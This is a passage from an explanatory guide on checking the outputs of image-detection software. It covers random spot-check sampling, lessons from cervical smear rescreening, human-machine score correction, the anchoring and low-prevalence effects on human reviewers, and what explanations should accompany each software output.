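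Analysts can save work by stopping as soon as the verdict is certain. Under the first plan, the batch fails at the first missed ship, even if that is on the tenth tile. But analysts should not stop or continue according to whether they like the result so far. Each plan alone passes a bad batch 5% of the time, but if analysts who find one missed ship in 299 tiles can switch to the second plan and continue to 473, the risk rises to 7.6%. The risk is higher still if they draw a fresh 300 tiles whenever the last sample contained an error. With a true miss rate of 1%, the chance of getting at least one clean sample in five attempts is 22%. A proper sequential plan fixes the stopping points beforehand and makes each one stricter, so that the total risk stays at 5%.

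Official inspections can be looser than this. *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997), guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes how federal contractors inspected laboratories that read cervical smears. They rechecked at least 0.1% of a laboratory's yearly volume and never fewer than 100 specimens, chosen at random but including work by every staff member. If they found serious discrepancies, the government could ask for a larger sample and send a pathologist. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 still leaves an upper limit of 3% on the error rate, so such an inspection is better at catching a very bad laboratory than at certifying a good one.

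### Rechecking cervical smears

Federal rules also require the same laboratories to review at least 10% of the cervical smears, or Pap smears, that their staff read as negative, unless the laboratory has only one person. A smear is a slide of cells that a technician examines for cancer or the changes that precede it. The first reader has traditionally been a person rather than software, but the statistical problem is the same as the coastguard's, because abnormal slides are rare and a missed one is hidden among thousands of true negatives.

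In an example from CDC, a laboratory found 20 abnormal slides in 1,000, and a second look at the other 980 found five more. More than 99% of the negative results were right, but the laboratory had missed five of 25 abnormal slides, or 20%. CDC considers a miss rate above 20% a possible sign of trouble, and puts the lowest rate achievable by manual screening at about 5%. If the laboratory had rechecked only 98 of the 980 negative slides, it would have had a 59% chance of finding none of the five.

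Researchers have often confused the two percentages. According to CDC's *False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, published miss rates ranged from under 1% to 93%, partly because some studies reported the share of negative results that were wrong instead of the share of abnormal slides that the laboratory missed. In random samples covering 15 years at one independent laboratory, 0.3 to 0.7% of negative results were wrong, and the laboratory missed 4 to 11% of abnormal slides.

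The 10% rule has been heavily criticized as a way of catching missed cases. Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, followed 6,135 smears for a year in a community clinic. Random review of 10% of the negatives found seven missed cases, and review of patients with clinical risk factors found 32. A quick look at every slide before the full reading found 132, took only twice as long as the random review, and raised the share of abnormal slides the laboratory caught from 71% to 92%. Arbyn and Schenck, in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, pooled earlier studies and estimated that a quick second look at all negative slides would find 4.7 times as many extra abnormal slides as full rescreening of a tenth of them, and 7.9 times as many with high-grade changes.

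A review of one slide in ten can be expected to find only about a tenth of the misses. In the clinic that Tavares's team studied, the random review found seven misses in a 10% sample. That suggests about 70 in all, with an interval of roughly 30 to 140, which is compatible with the 132 misses that the quick look found. The random review corrected few results, but it gave a rough estimate of the total number of misses.

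A more serious objection is that the second reader also misses abnormal cells. *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) used a trial in which an automated instrument also examined the 25,124 slides. Manual rescreeners missed 73% of the abnormal slides that the first readers had missed, counting even mild abnormalities, and their work lowered the laboratory's miss rate by less than one per cent. The paper concludes that laboratories cannot use routine rescreening to calculate their miss rate. If rescreeners catch only 27% of the misses, the five found in CDC's example imply about 18 in total, and the laboratory missed nearly half of its abnormal slides. Similarly, if the coastguard's analysts would spot only 80% of missed ships, 300 clean checks are consistent with up to about 920 missed ships instead of 735.

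*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) describes a way round this. A technician looks quickly at every slide first, and a colleague who doesn't know the result then reads it in full. The laboratory checks how many of the abnormal slides found in the full reading were missed in the quick look, and scales up its count of the full reading's misses accordingly. McGill University's hospital laboratory in Montreal did this for 51,792 smears. According to the corrected figures, its staff caught 85 to 88% of abnormal slides, and individuals caught between 64 and 100%. American laboratories that relied on rescreening mostly reported well above 95%.

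One argument for the 10% rule is that rescreening finds real errors at a bearable cost. In *Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears*, a laboratory rechecked 3,097 of its 31,914 slides over nine months, found seven errors in the original reports and judged the scheme worthwhile. At that rate, the whole set would contain about 72 errors, most of them uncorrected. Chang and Blank reviewed a study of an automated rescreening system that cost $40 per case. They preferred to keep the manual 10% check because the system found only a few more abnormal slides, and the abnormalities were mild and of uncertain significance.

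The profession has responded mainly by changing which slides go into the sample. *Prospective and Retrospective Review of Gynecologic Cytopathology* (Neal, Brainard and colleagues, 2013) reports a consensus that laboratories should include as many high-risk patients as possible and recheck every readily identifiable negative smear from a patient who tested positive for high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer. Most laboratories surveyed for the paper already rechecked more than 10% of negatives, but 72% said that high-risk cases made up less than a fifth of the sample. Laboratories have been slow to adopt the change. *Rescreening Practices of Negative Papanicolaou Tests With Positive Human Papillomavirus Test Result* (Goyal, Davey and colleagues) surveyed laboratories in a 2019 education programme, and 59% of those that replied did not use HPV results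 to choose slides. According to CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, the college's accreditation checklist now specifies that the 10% should include negative smears from patients whose first test was positive for HPV.

A sample weighted toward high-risk patients, like any targeted sample, is better for finding missed cases than for estimating how often cases are missed. CDC accepts only random rescreening for calculating a laboratory's miss rate.

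By 1999, all laboratories in Wales and 96% of those in England instead gave every negative slide a rapid second look, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme. The coastguard could do the same with all 74,000 "no ship" tiles. At two seconds per tile, this would take an analyst 41 hours, less time than 3,000 careful checks. The coastguard would first need to test how many ships an analyst spots at that speed, using tiles known to contain them.

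### Correcting totals

Checked images can also be used to correct the software's totals. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* describes a simple method from the Christie Hospital in Manchester. The hospital retests a sample of women with negative results after three months, assuming that their true condition has not changed. If the retest finds abnormalities in 1% of the sample, the hospital adds 1% of all its negative results to its count of abnormal cases. A sample of the positive results can show how many to subtract.

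The coastguard's corrected count of ships in the confident tiles is 6,000 − 120 + 0 = 5,880. Finding one missed ship in the second sample would have added 247 to this total and raised the upper limit on missed ships from 735 to about 1,160. The coastguard should therefore publish the interval with the total.

A team without a fresh sample might use error rates from an earlier test. Suppose software reports deer in a share q of the photographs, detects a share s of the photographs that contain deer, and raises false alarms on a share f of those that don't. The true share is then

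(q − f) / (s − f)

If the software reports deer in 5,000 of 100,000 photographs, with s at 90% and f at 1%, the corrected total is about 4,490. If f is really 2% at the new site, the total is about 3,410. This one-point difference in f lowers the total by about a quarter, which is a good reason to check current images instead of relying on an error rate from another site.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends the idea to averages and other statistics. To estimate an average, the team takes the software's average over all N images and adds the average difference between the human and machine values on n randomly chosen images:

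estimate = (1/N) Σ machine_i + (1/n) Σ (human_j − machine_j)

Suppose software scores the body condition of 100,000 deer from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.4. A person scores 200 randomly chosen deer, and the software's scores for those deer are on average 0.3 too high, so the corrected average is 3.1. If human scores vary between deer with a standard deviation of 1, the 200 human scores alone would give a margin of error of about 0.14. If the differences between human and software scores have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the corrected average has a margin of about 0.07, which would otherwise take about 800 human scores. The software can be inaccurate and still improve the estimate, as long as its errors vary less than the human scores do. If its errors vary more, the basic method is less precise than the human scores alone, and later versions of the method give the software's scores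 less weight in that case.

The North Carolina deer study by Cohen and colleagues built a statistical model of both human and machine scores. The data included 104,464 machine-scored images of solitary deer but only 92 human scores. The program was trained on another 2,869 images that people had scored, and it processed the whole set in about 40 minutes, work that would have taken a person more than five months. The model assumes that each deer has a true condition score that nobody observes directly, and that human and machine scores are both imperfect evidence of it. All the images in a sequence share one true score, so a long burst doesn't count as many separate deer. The model treats the machine's confidence scores as measurements rather than probabilities, and estimates their typical pattern for a thin or plump deer.

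Combining human and machine scores can help a lot when human labels are scarce. In the team's simulations, a model that used only human scores, covering 10% of the images, detected one real environmental effect in 51% of runs. Adding the machine's scores raised that to 98%, although a model using the machine's scores alone detected the effect in 94% of runs. With the real data, the combined model linked better condition to places with more deer, and worse condition to varied landscapes and green forest.

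The 92 human scores could do little to test those findings. They cover fewer than one image in a thousand and average about 18 for each of the five condition scores, too few to show, for example, whether the program misjudges thin deer in forests. No image had two human scores, so the team could not directly compare two people's judgements. The model started by assuming that human scorers are 95% accurate. Cohen's team acknowledge that the model needs a high proportion of human scores to benefit much from them, and expect the benefit to depend partly on how well calibrated the program is. To correct for a bias it has not yet identified, a project would need a larger random sample, with enough images from each habitat to estimate the program's errors there.

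## How the analyst should check each image

The calculations so far mostly treat the analyst's answer for each tile as correct. But analysts make mistakes, and they make more when targets are rare or when the software's answer is already on the screen. A good procedure therefore gets the analyst's judgement before showing her the software's output, and keeps a record that the coastguard can use to estimate how often she is wrong.

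For the 600 tiles in the coastguard's random sample, each check could go like this:

1. The analyst opens a tile without any box, label or confidence score. She decides whether it contains a ship, marks the ship's position, and records whether she is certain, fairly certain or unable to tell.
2. Once she has saved her answer, the screen shows the software's output and any explanation of it.
3. She records whether she agrees with the output and, if not, whether it is a false alarm, a missed ship or a box in the wrong place. She can change her mind, but her first answer stays on file.
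4. A second analyst judges every tile on which the first disagreed with the software or could not tell. He starts without the output or his colleague's answer, then looks at the spot in dispute.
5. He also judges a random share of the tiles on which the first analyst agreed with the software.

The analyst marks the ship's position because the software may draw its box around a rock in a tile that also contains a ship. A yes-or-no comparison would count that output as right, because the analyst and the software would both label the tile "ship".

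Without the last step, second readings could only lower the estimated error rate, because the second analyst would see only tiles on which the first had reported an error. The second analyst could reject a mistaken report but would never see a tile on which the first had overlooked an error. The second analyst would also know that every tile was in dispute.

The coastguard should shuffle the 300 "ship" tiles and the 300 "no ship" tiles together. If the analyst works through them as separate batches, she knows the software's answer before she opens each tile, so hiding the box achieves little.

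### Judging before or after seeing the output

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters if radiologists judge an X-ray before seeing the software's results. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. The software gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 0.6 or more. Eleven radiologists saw these results together with the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers first, then saw the results and could revise them.

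Radiologists who saw the software's results at once gave final answers that matched it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who judged first. Most findings are absent in most dogs, so agreement would be high in any case. The difference is clearer for findings that the software flagged, of which the first group reported 71% and the second 65%. The flag itself seems to have swayed the radiologists. Those who saw the results at once reported 20% of the findings that scored just below 0.6 and 48% of those just above it, while for those who judged first the rise was from 25% to 40%. Psychologists call this pull towards an early piece of information anchoring.

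Anchoring helps when the software is right and does harm when it is wrong. On findings where experts usually agree, when the software was right, radiologists who saw its results at once were 96% accurate and those who judged first were 94% accurate. When the software was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. These gaps are small for a study of 19 people, and overall accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, at 91% and 90%.

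A vet treating a dog might reasonably prefer to see the software's results immediately. Radiologists who saw the results immediately called the software useful for 36% of images, compared with 17% for those who judged the images first. They were also more likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with the software. When they saw a critical finding that it had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for the other group.

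A spot check instead aims to count the software's errors, so the analyst's accuracy on the wrong outputs matters most. Judging first seems slightly better on those outputs, and it took the radiologists no extra time, as both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image.

Judging first has a drawback, though, because analysts may stick to their own mistakes. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the software's results, and they kept about 95% of the answers that differed from the software's. The software was right on 94% of findings, more often than they were, so many of their disagreements must have been their own mistakes. The coastguard would overestimate the software's error rate if it counted every first disagreement as a software error, so a second analyst needs to look at the tiles where the first analyst and the software disagree.

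Earlier experiments with non-experts gave mixed results. Of three that Fogliato and colleagues cite, one found that judging first marginally improved accuracy, one found no difference, and one found that people relied less on wrong advice. The evidence supports judging first as a precaution that takes little effort and has a modest effect. If a photograph shows several animals and the software has labelled only one, the analyst may need to see the box to know which animal to judge. The screen can then show the box but hide the species name and score.

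### How people respond to an aid that is usually right

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear security laboratory, has run a series of experiments on people who search images with the help of imperfect software. The work was for nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries use nuclear material only as declared. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2022) describes two of the tasks.

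In the letter task, people looked for a T with a perfectly centred crossbar among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars, all in shades of grey on a cloudy background. Most participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Without help, they judged 79% of the images correctly: 90% of those without a T and 72% of those with one. Other participants saw boxes supposedly drawn by a machine-learning program. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, so that the "program" was right on 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 95% of the images. Even the aid that was right half the time improved overall accuracy, and better aids improved it more. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), which gives a fuller account, reports that accuracy rose from 80% without an aid to 87% with the worst one and 97% with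 the best.

Gastelum and colleagues report, however, that as the aid improved, people noticed a smaller share of its mistakes, both false alarms and missed targets. They also found that participants answered faster, and suggest that people were accepting the aid's answers instead of searching carefully. The 2024 account covers five experiments with more than 1,400 participants, and its results are less consistent. For two of these experiments, the table shows how often people answered correctly when the aid was wrong. The first used workers with a strong record on the site. The second was open to others, and each participant saw only one type of error.

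| Accuracy of the aid | False alarms noticed, strong record | Missed targets found, strong record | False alarms noticed, others | Missed targets found, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% | 78% | 48% |
| 80% | 97% | 67% | 74% | 43% |
| 90% | 89% | 52% | 64% | 37% |

Matzen and colleagues consider the decline clear only for false alarms among the experienced workers. People were poor at finding missed targets at every level of accuracy, and the downward trend among the other workers could be due to chance. The trend reversed in one version of the experiment, where two-thirds of the aid's errors were false alarms. People noticed 89% of the false alarms when the aid was 90% accurate, but only 58% when it was 70% accurate. The estimates for the most accurate aids are also based on very few errors. At 95% accuracy, each person saw only two plain false alarms and two plain misses.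 The participants also had little reason to care about the result, whereas a coastguard analyst presumably would care.

One comparison supports judging each image before seeing the aid's box. People working alone found 74% of the targets. In the three conditions above, even workers with strong records found only 52 to 67% of the targets that the aid missed. An unmarked image looks the same with or without an aid, so these workers were probably searching less thoroughly because they expected a box. An earlier Sandia test reported by Gastelum (2020) found no such loss, as people found 75% of missed targets with an aid and 74% without. None of these experiments asked people to judge first and then see the box, so they do not show how much of the loss that would prevent.

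### Why missed targets are harder to spot than false alarms

To check for a false alarm, the analyst looks at one boxed object and decides whether it is a ship. Because a missed target has no box, she has to search the whole image without knowing whether there is anything to find or when she has searched enough.

Response times in the Sandia experiments suggest that people accept false alarms and overlook missed targets for different reasons. People who wrongly accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, so they probably had not looked properly. People who overlooked a target the software had missed generally spent as long on the image as those who found it, so they had searched but not seen it. Telling people to be careful may help with the first problem but is less likely to help with the second.

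The wording of instructions made some difference. People who were told that correctly classifying the images *without* a T was the most important part of the task found more of the targets that the aid had missed. With the 70% aid, they found 51%, compared with 28% for people told that all images mattered equally. With the 90% aid, the figures were 38% and 30%. A direct warning that the aid might miss targets did not help. The coastguard could therefore ask its analysts to confirm that each apparently empty tile really is empty, which, unlike a warning to watch out for missed ships, gives them a task to complete on every tile.

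Gastelum and colleagues therefore recommend setting detectors to produce more false alarms and fewer misses, as many ecologists already do. That advice works well when an analyst sees every output, but less well when nobody reviews the outputs and a false alarm may result in a patrol boat being sent out. In a spot check, a clean sample of "no ship" tiles is weaker evidence than a clean sample of "ship" tiles of the same size, because the analyst is more likely to have overlooked an error in it.

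### Experts and novices

In the second Sandia task, people searched real photographs for the curved cooling towers found at some power stations, among images of smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2021) reported in an earlier presentation, *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML*, that the aid made people less accurate on photographs without a cooling tower, although it had helped with images without a T. The team suspected that many online participants did not know exactly what a cooling tower looks like, and recruited nuclear fuel cycle specialists from Sandia for comparison.

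Novices and experts both did better when the aid, which was right 80% of the time, gave a correct answer. When it was wrong, the novices did worse than they had without it, while the experts did about as well as before. A novice who sees a box around a wide chimney may not know enough to reject it. Even the experts coped less well with missed towers than with false alarms.

This comparison is weak evidence that expertise protects people. The 2022 paper describes it as a small case study with "a small number" of experts, and doesn't give the exact count. The experts worked at the laboratory that ran the experiment, and may have been more motivated than online participants paid a couple of dollars. Gastelum and colleagues expect experts to behave more like novices when they judge unfamiliar equipment. For example, an analyst who knows warships well may be a novice with fishing boats, or with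 images from a new radar satellite.

### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets people missed. When targets are rare, people also answer "nothing there" sooner and look at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Many important searches have very rare targets. In North America, for example, screening finds cancer in about three or four of every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *The message matters* cites an estimate that initial screening misses 20 to 40% of breast cancers, and identifies low prevalence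 as one cause.

Signal detection theory separates two possible explanations. People may become worse at telling targets from other objects, which would be a loss of sensitivity. Or they may demand more evidence before they say "target", which is a change in their criterion. With H for the share of targets a person reports, F for the share of empty images on which she reports a target, and z for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve:

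sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose an analyst finds 90% of ships and wrongly reports a ship in 10% of empty tiles. If she becomes more cautious and her false reports fall to 2% of empty tiles, but her sensitivity (her ability to tell ships from empty tiles) stays the same, she will find only about 70% of the ships and miss three times as many as before.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that the effect is mostly a change in how willing people are to answer "target". People became much more reluctant to do so when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The size of the effect is less certain. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished, and the team could obtain usable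 data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. They found no reliable difference in the effect between novices and professionals such as radiologists and security officers, so the coastguard can't assume that experience will protect its analysts from it.

Ships are extremely rare in a batch of only confident "no ship" tiles. Shuffling in the "ship" tiles helps, because about half of the 600 tiles then contain a ship. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies that told people after every image whether they had been right. In a long run of empty images, such feedback keeps confirming that "nothing there" is the safe answer. Revealing the software's output after each tile could have a similar effect. If a project has to check a mostly empty batch, it might do better to collect all the analyst's answers before revealing any outputs.

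### Inserting images with known answers

Airports deal with rare targets partly by adding artificial ones. Threat image projection, which many countries require, occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a traveller's bag. When the screener reports it, the system immediately displays a message that it was a test. Supervisors track each screener's results and can order retraining if the monthly score drops too low. The coastguard could also add tiles that it knows contain ships.

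Such images can improve the search as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for rare letters on a screen, and inserted extra images containing a target among the ordinary ones. In one experiment, students searched for both a T and an O, and one of these appeared in 80% of the inserted images. Detection of that letter in the ordinary images rose from about 70% to 79%. Detection of the other letter rose from 67% to 70%, which could have been chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the inserted images. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the inserted images, and did not examine more shapes overall, which may explain these results.

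This is a problem for the coastguard's shuffled batch. The software found the ships in the "ship" tiles, so many are probably large and clear. They may train the analyst to look for conspicuous ships when she needs to find small, faint or half-clouded ones. Test tiles should include such ships.

Students in Becker and colleagues' experiments did better when they received feedback on the inserted images, though feedback was not essential. This does not contradict the meta-analysis, because the feedback came only on images with a target and so reminded students that targets do appear. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier study tested seven remedies, and only short bursts of frequent targets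 with feedback helped people find rare targets. These bursts also increased false alarms.

A test image measures whether a particular analyst finds a particular kind of target under test conditions, and the result can be misleading. A ship pasted into a tile may have sharp edges or the wrong shadow, and analysts may learn to recognise pasted ships. Images of real ships avoid this problem, but the coastguard knows about those ships only because someone or something has already found them, so the hardest ones to find are likely to be missing from the test. If analysts normally see the software's output first, each test tile has to carry a false "no ship" output, because a correct box would give the answer away.

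One good source of real misses would be tiles where a vessel's radio transponder showed it was present when the satellite passed, but the software reported no ship. The evidence for these misses does not depend on anyone spotting the ship in the image. However, this source leaves out small boats without transponders and vessels that have switched theirs off.

Small tests also give imprecise results. An analyst who finds 40 of 50 test ships scores 80%, with a 95% interval from about 66% to 90%, so the coastguard will usually have to pool the scores of several analysts. It must also leave the test tiles out when it calculates the software's error rate.

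### Correcting for what analysts miss

If ships are present in a share p of the "no ship" tiles, and analysts notice a share s of them, then each check turns up a missed ship with probability s × p instead of p. The chance that n checks are all clean becomes (1 − s × p)^n, and the rule of three from the previous section becomes

upper limit ≈ 3 / (n × s)

If analysts notice only half of the missed ships, a clean sample of 300 allows a miss rate of about 2% rather than 1%.

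| Share of missed ships that analysts notice | Upper limit after 300 clean checks | Missed ships this allows in 74,000 tiles | Clean checks needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 735 | 299 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 920 | 373 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1,470 | 598 |
| 25% | 4.0% | 2,940 | 1,197 |

At 50%, the software's confident outputs could miss up to one ship in five, compared with one in nine if the analysts were perfect. The true value of s is also uncertain, so an organisation that wants a cautious limit can use the lower end of the interval from its test images. Using 66% instead of 80% raises the limit after 300 clean checks from 1.2% to 1.5%.

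Analysts also report ships that are not there, and when real errors are rare, a few such reports can distort the result badly. Suppose analysts report ships in 3 of the 300 "no ship" tiles, or 1%. If they notice half of the real ships and wrongly report one in 0.5% of empty tiles, the correction that the previous section applied to the software's totals works for them as well:

(1% − 0.5%) / (50% − 0.5%) ≈ 1%

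If transponder records confirm all three ships, there are no false reports to subtract, and the estimate is 1% / 50% = 2%. The same three reports could therefore mean about 750 missed ships or about 1,480, so resolving a few disputed tiles is well worth the time. The second analyst also has an easier job than the first, because he can examine a marked spot instead of searching the whole tile.

A project without test images can estimate s as the Montreal hospital laboratory did with cervical smears, by calculating the share of one reader's finds that a second reader also found independently. The coastguard could have a second analyst check some of the doubtful tiles that people already review. The estimate will be too high if both analysts miss the same faint ships. The coastguard would also be applying it to confident "no ship" tiles, which may differ from doubtful ones.

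### When experts disagree

Sometimes nobody can say for certain what an image shows. In the veterinary study, the reference answers came from 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the X-rays earlier, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them had reported it. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult X-rays. Still, if 12 radiologists split six to six, the finding counts as present, and software that reports it is correct. If one of those six had not reported the finding, the same output would count as a false alarm.

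*Trucks Don't Mean Trump* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Chen and colleagues, 2022) measures people's mistakes against election results, because measuring them against the consensus of other people is circular. It uses a *New York Times* quiz in which readers looked at street scenes and guessed whether the neighbourhood had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden in 2020. Readers made more than 16 million guesses about 10,000 images. In the test set, individual guesses were right 63% of the time, and the majority guess for each image was right 71% of the time.

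The team divided the errors into bias, variance and noise. Bias is a mistake that people share, such as treating pickup trucks as stronger evidence of a Trump neighbourhood than they are. Variance is inconsistency between people who look at the same image. Noise comes from the image, which may not contain the answer. If the only Trump supporter in a Biden neighbourhood has a large flag outside, "Trump" is a sensible but wrong guess. Variance and noise contributed more to the errors than bias did.

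Adding more analysts reduces variance, which is why the majority did better than individuals, but it does not remove a bias that all the analysts share. Nor can more votes settle whether a grey smudge is a barge or a rock. The coastguard needs other information for that, such as a transponder record, a sharper image or a later satellite pass. If none exists, the analysts should mark the tile "unable to tell" rather than guess. Suppose they find 6 definite false alarms among 300 "ship" tiles and cannot settle another 9. The error rate in the sample is then between 2% and 5%, before allowing for sampling error. Dropping the nine tiles would give 2.1% and hide the fact that this figure excludes the hardest images.

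### Whether analysts lose their skill

If software handles most images, analysts will look at far fewer. Arthur, Ayers and colleagues argue in *Human-On-The-Loop* that this will make analysts less sensitive to the faint signs they have learned to recognise. Three of the four work at NGA, and they object to designs in which people "simply validate the results". They quote the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who warned in 1983 that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts.

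The concern is plausible, but the article does not measure it. Its main evidence is an analogy with London taxi drivers, whose brains differ physically from those of bus drivers, and with people who remember routes less well when they use navigation apps. Neither comparison shows how quickly an image analyst's skill fades or how much practice would preserve it. An analyst who no longer has to scan thousands of empty tiles might spend the time on difficult images and improve.

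If analysts lost skill, the spot check would make the software look better than it is. Suppose 2% of "no ship" tiles contain a ship and analysts notice 80% of those ships. They will find ships in about 1.6% of the tiles they check. If they later notice only 50%, the figure will fall to 1%, and the coastguard may wrongly conclude that its software has improved. To prevent this, the coastguard can regularly give analysts new test images of similar difficulty and use the latest scores to correct the error rate. Judging tiles before seeing the output also gives analysts some practice, but 600 tiles at a minute each is only ten hours' work. If scores start to fall, analysts will need regular time to search whole images without the software.

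## What the explanation beside each output should contain

After an analyst saves her own answer, the screen shows her the software's output with an explanation. She then decides whether the output is right, and whether it is right for a reason that will hold on other images. For example, a classifier that separates dogs from cats by colour labels a black dog correctly but may mislabel a white one, so the classifier's owner would want to know that it relies on colour.

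*Gravity and Flight* (2026) splits the check in a similar way for models that interpret satellite images. It first compares the model's description with the image, then assesses whether the description supports the model's conclusion. A "ship" output can fail at either step. The boxed shape may lack the bow that the model described, or it may be a real hull in a dry dock when the coastguard wants ships at sea.

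*Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2020) also distinguishes between how well a model identifies a visible sign and how well that sign indicates the event an inspector cares about. A model could identify steam above a cooling tower every time and still mislead an inspector if steam is a poor guide to whether the power station is running. An explanation should therefore name the sign, such as a hull outline, and let the analyst conclude what the ship is doing.

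### What to show when the software reports a ship

Five items help with these decisions: the context, the feature being looked for and its position, the confidence score and how often outputs with that score have been correct, the nearest alternative, and any conditions under which the analysis is known to fail. Each item takes time to read, and there is a case for leaving it out.

The explanation should include context, meaning the wider scene along with the place, time, sensor and, if possible, an earlier image. For example, a grey rectangle that has been in the same spot for a month is probably part of a pier. However, the analyst may guess from the surroundings instead of looking. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected the spoken reasoning of 501 radiologists and trainees on about 50,000 chest X-rays. For 25,666 of these images, at least one reader mentioned the patient's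 history or similar context and at least one did not. Readers who mentioned it agreed more with the original hospital report on 29% of these images and less on 27%. Even this small net gain may be misleading, because the original reports contained the same context and could have been influenced by it.

The explanation should mark the feature the software was looking for, at the spot where it was found, even if every other item has to be cut. The mark gives the analyst something definite to check, such as a 42-metre hull outline at a particular spot. But it also draws her eye, so she may overlook a second ship nearby. If nobody has tested whether the software used the named feature, a plain box is less misleading.

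A confidence score means little without a track record, such as "36 of 40 checked outputs like this one were right". Dorton and Harper, in *Trustable AI*, point out that a commander would probably not act on an analyst's finding if the only reason given was a score of ".79". But a track record comes from other tiles, and an impressive one may persuade the analyst to accept the output for this tile without checking it properly. A coastguard that only wants to count errors could leave the score off the checking screen and show it to the duty officers who rely on the outputs.

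The nearest alternative gives the analyst a specific comparison to make. If the software's second choice was a floating pontoon, she can check whether the object has square ends. But the software can choose only from its own list of labels, which may not include the true answer. A detector whose only label is "ship" has no second choice, so the coastguard would have to suggest one from its records of past false alarms.

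Dorton and Harper's main story shows why the explanation should list the conditions in which the software is known to fail. A junior sailor on an aircraft carrier reported a dangerous aerial threat, and the officer on duty nearly called the crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not be there. The software was set to label every contact as the most dangerous type it could not rule out, and the sailor did not know this. Dorton and Harper collected nine stories from naval intelligence about gaining or losing trust in such tools, and understanding how the tool worked played a part in eight. Nine stories are too few to show how common the problem is, but a one-line note about the setting would have helped this sailor. The argument against such notes is that people stop reading a warning that appears on every image. In Sandia's letter task, the general warning about missed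 targets did not help, so the coastguard should show a warning only on tiles where the condition applies.

### What to show when the software reports nothing

A "no ship" output has no feature to mark, and many systems show nothing beside it. In the Sandia test that Gastelum and colleagues presented, most versions of the aid marked targets and left other images unmarked. When the aid was right, accuracy rose from 74% to over 90% on images with a target but stayed at about 91% on images without one, where the aid showed nothing.

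An unmarked image also doesn't show how well the software searched. Sharma and colleagues tested a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 150 normal chest X-rays and 150 that showed disease. It called nearly all of them normal, so it was right on 94.7% of the normal X-rays but only 7.3% of those showing disease. A "nothing found" output from that model is therefore weak evidence that an X-ray is normal.

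The explanation for an empty tile should therefore cover what the software searched for (including the smallest ship it can detect), which parts of the image were usable, and which near-matches it rejected. If the minimum ship size is the same for every tile, the coastguard can put it in the analysts' instructions instead.

The usable area is worth showing when a tile has cloud, glare or missing data, but it is clutter on a clear tile. It should come from a separate measurement, because a model may not detect that an image is poor. When Sharma's team blurred X-rays, the outputs of three of four models always mentioned the poor quality, but those of Google's medical model MedGemma 1.5 did so for only 20% of the images. For low-resolution copies, the rates ranged from 12% to 90% across the four models.

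Rejected near-matches are the places that scored highest for "ship" but stayed below the threshold. They show the analyst where errors are most likely. Two or three are enough, because even an empty tile has a highest-scoring spot, and a long list of waves could waste her time or tempt her to report one as a ship.

### Two specimen explanations

The details below are invented. In the first specimen, the tile shows a ship beside a pier.

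| Item | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Output | Ship present, one box. |
| Context | North pier of a fishing harbour, 14 May, 10:20. Optical satellite, 1-metre pixels, no cloud. The berth was empty on 11 May. |
| Looked-for feature | Hull outline about 42 metres long, marked on the image. Pointed at the east end, with a strip of dark water between hull and pier. |
| Score and observed accuracy | 0.97. Analysts have checked 40 "ship" outputs beside piers, and 36 were right (90%, plausible range 76% to 97%). |
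| Nearest alternative | Floating pontoon, 0.02. A pontoon would normally have two square ends. |
| Known condition of failure | The software sometimes mistakes pier footings for ships at low tide. The tide was low in this image. |
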